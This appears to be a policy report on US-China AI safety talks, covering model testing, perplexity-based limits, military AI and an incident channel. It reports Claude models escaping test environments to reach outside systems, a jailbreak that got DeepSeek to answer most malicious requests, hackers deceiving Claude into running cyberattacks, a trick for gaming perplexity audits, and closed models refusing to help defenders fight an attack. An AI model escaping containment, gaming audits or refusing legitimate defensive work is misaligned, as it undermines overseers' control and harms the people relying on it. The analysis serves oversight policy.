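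Hacking is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Testers give the model a program with a known flaw, or a simulated company network, and let it work alone. The result depends on how much computing time they allow and how good the model's tools are, so a careless tester may make a model look safer than it is. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, therefore uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process, including the questions and the test conditions. It also warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected.

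The developer should set a threshold before it sees the test results. Some companies publish frameworks that name abilities they would not tolerate without strong safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Testers then try to get past the safeguards, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5.

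### Who tests, and what the law requires

In the United States, developers do most of the testing themselves. The government's main testing body is CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role in June 2025. Its parent, the standards agency NIST, recently started calling it CAISSI, in line with Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence".

No federal law requires developers to submit models for testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished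 the detailed framework in August. It covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. They had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so a Chinese negotiator could not have read the American rules.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. California's SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they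 assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model, but it sets no minimum result that a model must achieve.

Companies still have reason to cooperate with voluntary tests. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government used a different power to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that refuses a test has to consider that officials could use that power again.

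China has a compulsory test, but it mostly covers risks from content. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A technical document of February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, set numerical thresholds. Testers had to sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of ordinary questions. Most of the risks listed in the document concerned content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

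Most research on weapons and hacking takes place outside the filing system. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities and state-backed institutes and represents them abroad, but it cannot require companies to undergo tests. One of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable dangers. In July 2025 the laboratory reported testing American and Chinese models against these lines. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

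Neither country is known to require an independent test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The two governments would therefore be negotiating over testing that both mostly leave to companies and researchers.

### Five depths of exchange

Two governments can cooperate on testing to very different degrees. The further they go, the more each learns about the other's models.

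| What they share | What each side gains | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better tests and common terms | Little, apart from its testers' skill |
| Thresholds | Knowledge of when the other would hold a model back | How much danger it tolerates |
| Results | Early warning of new dangers | How advanced its laboratories are, and what they can attack |
| Recognition of each other's tests | Fewer repeated tests for companies | Test records, and some control over its own market |
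| Each other's models | First-hand knowledge of the rival's best systems | The abilities of unreleased models |

Bessent's speech of 10 November belongs in the first row. The Straits Times reported him discussing best practices, but not thresholds, results or access to models.

Much of this knowledge is already public. According to NIST, its testing centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which Chinese researchers can also read. Private talks would be more useful for practical matters that laboratories rarely publish, such as how to stop a hacking model from escaping its test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed outside systems without permission. If a Chinese model did this to an American company, the company might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state.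 Better containment would help both countries without revealing how strong either one's models are.

Sharing thresholds would take little more trust, since several companies already publish theirs. Sharing test results is more sensitive, because the rival would learn that an unreleased model can, for example, break into a particular kind of industrial controller, and perhaps how to do it.

Former American officials have openly described talks as a way to learn about China's weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" and into vulnerabilities it might exploit (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read these remarks too, and may decide to share very little in the talks.

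If the two governments recognised each other's tests, companies would save almost nothing, because the leading American developers do not serve China. The governments would also have to agree on what makes a model safe. China's filing test requires a model to refuse some political questions, while CAISI measures such refusals as censorship, so a model could fail one country's test because of what it did to pass the other's. This disagreement matters less for biological weapons and hacking, where both governments want some of the same refusals.

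Testing each other's models would benefit China more than it would the United States. American testers can already download many of China's best models, but Chinese testers have no such access to Mythos, and Washington is not going to grant it for the sake of a safety exchange. Testers who send private questions to a model on the rival's servers also risk having its developer record the questions and train the next model on the answers.

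### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models without waiting for an agreement. Its first large report, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The table gives some results from these tests and from CAISI's report on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

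| Chinese model | What the testers measured | Chinese result | American result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SMT 2025, a mathematics contest | 93.1% | 91.8% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K3 | Exploits that ran the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
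| Kimi K3 | Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 using 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. They also built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into and take over. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would usually be harder to attack.

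The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so the comparison measures the most that each model can do. A criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days. The weaker Chinese model might therefore be more useful to an ordinary criminal.

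Weak refusals can also help defenders, a benefit that a test would miss if it only counted refusals. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off an attack, so the team used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

These evaluations provide information about safety, but American officials have also used them to promote American products. When CAISI published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it proved that American AI dominated, and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI stressed that the model lagged behind leading American ones, although it beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. CAISI also measured how often the model's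 answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English) and counted its downloads, which are irrelevant to whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

The choice of tests can also change the estimated gap between the two countries. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's technical paper had estimated the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Each had a motive to prefer its own figure, since DeepSeek wants customers and the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, wants to show that American models are better.

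The Chinese government is not known to have responded in detail to CAISI's figures. Chinese officials have instead pointed to the dangers of American models, as Chen Yixin did in September. The Shanghai laboratory's tests of American models are a more useful response, because they show that Chinese researchers can evaluate foreign models too.

### Has anyone tested together?

No joint test by Chinese and Western government bodies is publicly known. The United States and Britain have tested models together since 2024, and both belong to an international network of testing institutes that has run joint exercises but does not include China. American and Chinese researchers have separately tested models from both countries, but with different tasks and settings, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

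A parallel test would be a modest way to start. Both governments could download the same two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, run the same tasks on their own machines, and compare scores. If their results differed, they would have to find out whether the cause was a bug, a shorter time limit or a less skilful tester. Each side would reveal something about how well its testers can bring out a model's abilities, but neither would have to open its laboratories to the other.

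A meaningful comparison would also need enough attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If a treaty set the limit at 20 percent, ten runs would be too few to show whether the model was above or below it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Leading American developers are already arguing over how to measure a limit. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

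Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a text. This stage is known as pretraining. Suppose the model gives the correct token at each of N positions a probability p. Its loss L is:

L = −(1/N) × (the sum of ln p over all N positions)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

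Pachocki expects further new capabilities once log-perplexity, or loss, falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit. This approach is attractive because perplexity measures general ability, so developers would not have to predict which dangerous skill will appear next.

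Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining: laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

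Pretraining loss can fail to reflect large gains in capability, as OpenAI's models show. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

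Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a cap would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behaved similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and the effect might be smaller because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

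Loss per token can also mislead in comparisons between companies, because their software may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.70. If the other's divides it into 1,250, the loss per token is 0.56, and the second model looks better although it is not. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's for this reason. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem if both companies used the same text.

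Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model trained never to produce the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look incapable. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training methods and data. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, partly because companies could improve it over time, but they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance. Pachocki does not say who that third party would be.

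### What this means for a treaty threshold

Perplexity would be more useful for deciding which models to test than which to ban. If a model's perplexity fell below an agreed level, its developer would have to test it for specific dangers before release. A developer could still manipulate the score to avoid these tests, so governments would also need other triggers, such as the computing power used in training.

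The number would also go out of date quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data for the research organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old pace, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its best model's log-perplexity. At the new pace, it would take about four months. The US and China took longer than that to arrange their first meeting in 2026. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the data, since OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code.

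The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar dispute over measurement. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. The rock under the American site in Nevada weakened the waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site, so Soviet explosions of the same size looked bigger. American officials accused Moscow of breaking the limit. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments, and the treaty entered into force two years later.

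A parallel test of open-weight models could serve the same purpose for AI, preferably before anyone writes a numerical limit into a treaty. It would have to measure particular abilities, such as breaking into a defended network, as well as perplexity. If two governments get different scores for the same downloadable model, they cannot yet agree on a limit for secret ones.

### Testing under the five tests

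The ratings compare an exchange of methods, a parallel test and a common perplexity limit. The exchange of methods is close to what Bessent described. Neither government is known to have proposed the other two.

| Test | Exchange of methods | Parallel test of open-weight models | Common perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Moderate | Moderate | Doubtful |
| Little effect on relative position | Passes | Passes | Fails |
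| Compliance that can be seen | Partly | Passes | Fails without auditors |
| Authority able to commit | Passes | Passes | Needs the companies or new law in the US |
| Separability from chips | Passes | Mostly passes | Fails |

Both governments would lose if a poorly tested model helped criminals attack banks or hospitals. Sharing testing methods would reduce that danger only slightly, because many are already public and either side could keep its best ones to itself. In a parallel test, each government could rerun the other's tests on the same weights and would notice if the results did not make sense.

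A perplexity limit set near the best American score would force American companies to stop while Chinese ones caught up, but Washington wants to keep its lead. Beijing would complain that American chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to reach the limit, and would probably demand more chips in return for signing. Both countries could still keep competing by improving their models through reinforcement learning.

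The main obstacle to the smaller steps is political. CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory could compare tests without new legislation, but they would need instructions from senior officials. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected such calls in early October, a week after agreeing to the dialogue. Bessent's speech in November suggests that the administration will tolerate an exchange of methods if it looks technical. Beijing would first have to name a participating institution, and may reasonably ask whether the Commerce Department would use the results in its next argument against Chinese models.

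## Military use and human control

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent named only one concrete subject for the dialogue besides testing, which was keeping human judgment in command. Negotiators need to separate two questions about military AI. The first is whether a country's companies may supply AI models to the rival's armed forces, which is a matter for export law. The second is how much each country may let AI do for its own forces. Both governments have strict rules against equipping the other's military, but they have promised each other very little about how their own forces use AI.

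### Export rules on military customers

American export law has separate rules for foreign armed forces in general and for their intelligence units. Under the military end-user rule, a company needs a licence to send certain listed items to the armed forces, national police or government intelligence agencies of China and a few other countries. The rule also covers civilian organisations that support military work, such as a shipyard that repairs warships. It applies only if the exporter knows, or has strong reason to suspect, who the user is or what the item is for.

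The military-intelligence rule, in force since March 2021, is stricter. It covers everything subject to American export law, even ordinary office software, if the exporter knows that an intelligence unit of the Chinese armed forces will use it. A related rule bars American companies from providing services to such units without a licence. The ban on services matters for hosted access because the Commerce Department has long held that customers who use software on a provider's servers without downloading it have not received an export.

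Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported for Reuters that Lutnick acted after warning in June 2026 of an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence could use Anthropic's models or obtain them by diversion. The military-intelligence rule has almost the same wording, and lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter if it sees an unacceptable risk of such use or diversion. The department therefore probably relied on this rule, although it has not published the letter.

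The rule names only certain countries. The June order on foreign access went much further, presumably because officials feared that anyone abroad might pass the access on.

China has similar rules. Its 2020 Export Control Law requires exporters of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to submit documents on the end user and end use. Foreign buyers may not change the end use or pass the item on without permission. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China's Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use items to American military users and restricted shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing suspended the restriction on the metals in November 2025 as part of the trade truce, but left the military ban in force.

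That ban covers only goods and technology that China controls as dual-use items, and no general-purpose AI model is known to be among them. The October 2026 draft covers some models, but under a separate system based mainly on what the technology is and whether it leaves China.

### Why a general-purpose model strains these rules

Officials wrote the end-use rules with equipment in mind. A machine tool stays in one factory, where an inspector can see whether it makes parts for airliners or fighter jets. A frontier model has no fixed use and can translate both hotel menus and intercepted messages. A request to repair a supply database looks much the same whether it comes from a supermarket chain or an army depot.

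Diversion to military use is also harder to detect with AI models than with machine tools. A machine tool has to be physically moved, but a university researcher with a legitimate account can email a model's answer to a military laboratory, and the provider would have no record of the email.

Automatic screening can be of limited help because most of the accounts it flags may belong to innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million foreign users, of whom 1,000 work for military intelligence. Its software flags 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 military intelligence workers and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to military intelligence. The provider could investigate all of the roughly 11,000 accounts, but cutting them all off would anger many ordinary customers.

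The American rules also treat Chinese civilian and military intelligence agencies differently. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency that American prosecutors have linked to several large hacking campaigns, counts as a military end user rather than as military intelligence, so only the narrower list of items applies to it. A model that can break into a power company's network is equally dangerous whether a civilian or a military agency uses it.

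### Military use of commercial models

Each country's armed forces already use commercial AI, and each has also benefited from the other's technology or tried to.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memo calling for an "AI-first" military. *World Weekly*, a programme on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, contrasted the memo with a recent American mistake. According to CCTV's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), CNN reported in September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to stop and board the ship when officers rechecked the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. CCTV has an interest in publicising American errors, but the case illustrates how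 human review can catch an AI error before forces act on it.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The administration rejected an American supplier's limit on autonomous weapons, so it may also be reluctant to accept one from China.

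China's forces have used both Chinese and American models. In 2024 researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built for military intelligence work by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not take the model back. Reuters later found many references to DeepSeek in PLA procurement documents, and in February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology.

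Closed American models have not been entirely out of reach either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security company.

The two governments' bans on supplying each other's forces are only partly effective, and they restrict the rival's military use of AI rather than each government's own. The governments could agree to relax the bans in exchange for each other doing the same, but no American president is likely to let Chinese intelligence use Mythos in return for access to DeepSeek models that the Pentagon could download anyway.

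### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Besides their statement on human control of nuclear weapons, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. CCTV's Chinese summary and the American readout both include the two points.

The United States had already made a broader promise. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in pledging human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China and Russia to match this pledge. The principle Xi accepted six months later covers only the decision itself.

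The difference could matter in a crisis. Suppose an AI system reads satellite data and reports 200 incoming missiles. If a president then orders a counterattack, a human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but may have relied entirely on the system's report. The 2022 pledge would also require people to be involved in producing the warning.

The statement did not define control or provide for any checks, and neither government is known to have cancelled a project because of it. Both governments gave up little by making it, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. Neither country gains much by removing people from the decision, as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back later. The statement is therefore easy to keep, and it provides little evidence of whether the two governments would accept a limit that required them to give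 something up.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which AsiaOne quotes, varies from one sentence to the next.

| Source | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Bessent, first description | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Humans always "involved" |
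| Bessent, same sentence | "major military actions" | AI not "autonomous" |
| Bessent, later in the interview | The launch of a "major military operation" | A human "involved" |
| Xi, in the Chinese readout | AI in general | Human control |

If the pledge covers "any" military decision, it is too broad for either country to keep, because automatic guns on warships already fire without waiting for approval. If it covers only "major" actions, AI could launch a small attack on its own, such as sinking a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait, which might kill ten people and still start a war. Bessent did not explain what makes an action major.

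The human role is also weaker than in 2024. A junior officer who presses a button without knowing what it does is "involved" but has little control. If the pledge covers only the launch of an operation, a general could approve a campaign and then leave the software to choose targets.

No available Chinese text confirms the pledge. Xinhua's Chinese and English readouts both refer to human control only in general terms, and neither mentions military decisions. Xi was no more specific during the September talks in Washington, according to Xinhua.

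A week after the summit, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman had an opportunity to confirm the pledge but did not mention AI. At a press conference on 26 November, a journalist mentioned the Shenzhen meeting and asked the spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, whether China would welcome a visit from the US defence secretary. Chen said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' consensus, according to the Ministry of National Defense's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

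The Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Trump as saying on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, with no reference to armed forces. That leaves open whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described. Chinese readouts are often short, so he may well have. But Beijing published a commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024, which makes its silence this time harder to dismiss.

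### Two national definitions

Military writers often distinguish three degrees of human control. A person may approve each attack ("in the loop"), watch the system and stop it if necessary ("on the loop"), or leave it to select and attack targets without supervision ("out of the loop"). Campaigners for a treaty prefer the term "meaningful human control", which would also require the person to understand the situation and have time to think. Neither the American nor the Chinese position includes these additional requirements.

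The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities.

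China has called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers for United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022, it listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control during the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of circumstances or targets.
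5. It can learn from its surroundings and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be prohibited, the ban would cover almost no real weapons. Armies have little use for a weapon they cannot switch off, and a manufacturer could make any design acceptable by adding a stop button. China could therefore support a prohibition in Geneva without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

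The two policies differ on a drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own but that its operator can recall. The United States would consider it an autonomous weapon and would normally require senior review. Under China's classification, it would probably be acceptable. The two governments could both say that humans control the drone but disagree about whether it is autonomous.

### Four hard cases

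A negotiator could test any version of the pledge by applying it to particular operations.

In the cyber campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI agents running on Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important points in each attack. That would meet a standard that only requires people to be "involved". The pledge may not apply at all, because it is unclear whether breaking into a network is a "major military action", and an operation meant only to steal files can become major if an agent shuts down a hospital by mistake. The Pentagon's directive offers no model because it exempts cyber operations. A workable rule might require a person to approve entry into each new network and any step that could damage a system.

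In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a target. Israel's military disputed the report and said that analysts examined targets independently. At 20 seconds each, an officer could review 180 names in an hour. If 10 percent of the names were wrong and the officer noticed half of those, nine people would be approved by mistake every hour, even though a human had reviewed each name.

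**Missile defence.** A missile flying at one kilometre a second, first visible to a ship's radar at 30 kilometres, arrives in 30 seconds. If 20 such missiles come at once, the crew has a second and a half for each. The US and Chinese navies therefore both have guns that can fire automatically, which a pledge of human control over "any" military decision would prohibit. It is more sensible to require human control earlier, when a captain decides whether to turn on the automatic mode. American policy already allows for this by exempting some supervised defences of ships and bases from senior review.

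Supervision can still fail in missile defence. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

An army cannot tell from approval records alone whether a commander is evaluating an AI system's recommendations or simply accepting them. Suppose the system recommends 100 strikes and the commander approves them all. If each recommendation independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, there is about a 37 percent chance that all 100 were right, in which case a careful commander would have approved them too. An army could test its officers by inserting deliberately bad recommendations into exercises and counting how many they reject. Neither the US nor China would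 want to show the other its scores, but each could promise to run the exercises.

In these cases, a pledge would make much difference only if it specified when people must decide, what they must know, and whether they have time to refuse. Bessent's wording specifies none of this. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, covers steps towards agreement on acceptable uses of AI in national security and is closer to the level of detail officials would need.

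### The military-AI summits

Since 2023, international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced broad declarations, none of them legally binding. The United States issued its own political declaration, which more than 50 countries joined.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Issued it | Did not join |
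| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

As these texts have become more specific, the two countries have moved away from them. The Hague document mostly called for discussion. The Seoul blueprint dealt with practical matters, including human control over nuclear weapons, and China declined to endorse it. Two months later, however, Xi accepted a similar principle with Biden. China apparently found it easier to promise this to the United States than to sign a text that many other governments had drafted.

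The Trump administration seems to have a similar preference. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. A two-country text on military AI therefore has better prospects than a new multilateral declaration.

### Whether a vague pledge is worth having

Critics of the Shenzhen pledge can point out that it restrains almost nothing. Both armed forces already have people who order major operations, so each government can keep the promise without changing its plans. Neither can see inside the other's command posts to check compliance. If AI gives a faster army the advantage in a war over Taiwan, commanders will be tempted to reduce the human role to a formality, which the pledge's phrase "a human being involved" would allow.

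The pledge could make an accident more dangerous. If Chinese officers believe that an American must approve every attack, they may mistake an attack by a malfunctioning American drone for a deliberate one. A clear pledge would need to include a way to report such malfunctions quickly.

Vague norms can still last and become useful. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration gave officials on both sides a principle to cite during the arms-control talks that followed, although it banned no weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and made nuclear threats, so the norm did not control what leaders said under pressure.

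A norm on human control could work in the same limited way. An American lawyer or a Chinese general who thought a new system too automatic could cite the leaders' agreement in an internal argument. Each government would also find it harder to blame software for an attack if it had promised that a person would be responsible. These benefits depend on soldiers knowing about the promise, which is a good reason to include it in a published Chinese text.

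The nuclear statement fits Schelling's preference for lines based on differences of kind. It is fairly clear whether a person made the decision to use a nuclear weapon, whereas whether a cyberattack was "major" or an officer was sufficiently involved in choosing a target is a matter of degree.

### Military AI under the five tests

The table rates the export question separately from two kinds of human control.

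| Test | Supplying the rival's forces | Human control of nuclear use | Human control of other major operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Fails | Strong | Moderate |
| Little effect on relative position | Fails | Passes | Doubtful |
| Compliance that can be seen | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Authority able to commit | Passes | Passes | Needs orders to both militaries |
| Separability from chips | Fails | Passes | Mostly passes |

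The two governments have almost nothing to negotiate on military end use. Each wants to deny its models to the other's forces, so they have no common interest in relaxing the bans. The subject also cannot be separated from the chip dispute, because Washington has justified its chip controls since 2022 largely by the risk that China's military will use the chips to train and run AI.

Human control is a more promising subject for talks because each side would be restraining itself. Compliance is hard to check, but this is tolerable for nuclear weapons because a government would gain little from secretly letting a machine decide whether to use them. The temptation to cheat is greater in conventional operations. A drone that waits for permission to attack can look identical to one that does not, and the difference may be a setting that a soldier can change in a minute. Whether each side had complied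 would probably become clear in the next war, but that would be too late for arms control.

Trump and Xi can each instruct their armed forces on human control, Trump as commander-in-chief and Xi as chair of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. But the Treasury secretary announced the pledge, and neither leader is publicly known to have ordered his forces to carry it out. The defence officials who would have to apply it already meet, and could work on definitions if their leaders told them to. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026).

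The most realistic next step is for Trump and Xi to reaffirm the 2024 nuclear statement in matching texts and extend it to the warnings a leader would act on. They could also promise that people will check any AI system's report of an attack against a separate source before it reaches a president as confirmed. Both countries would give up little military advantage, and chips would not be affected. This would leave drones, cyberattacks and target lists for later, when the two militaries might at least have agreed on what "major" means.

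## Warning each other about AI incidents

The incident channel is the only practical mechanism the two governments have agreed to build for AI. Neither would have to give up a model, a customer or a weapon to join it, so it should be easier to accept than limits on access, custody or military use. But it might go unused. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, American officials tried to reach Beijing during a crisis and found nobody willing to talk.

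### What the governments agreed

In September both governments agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House described the dialogue as already established, but the two sides still had to build the channel, according to the text reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the idea for the alert system came from Washington, but that Bessent did not explain how it would work when he told reporters about it in New York. By November he was describing a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

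Chinese officials have said less. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to the news agency Sputnik.

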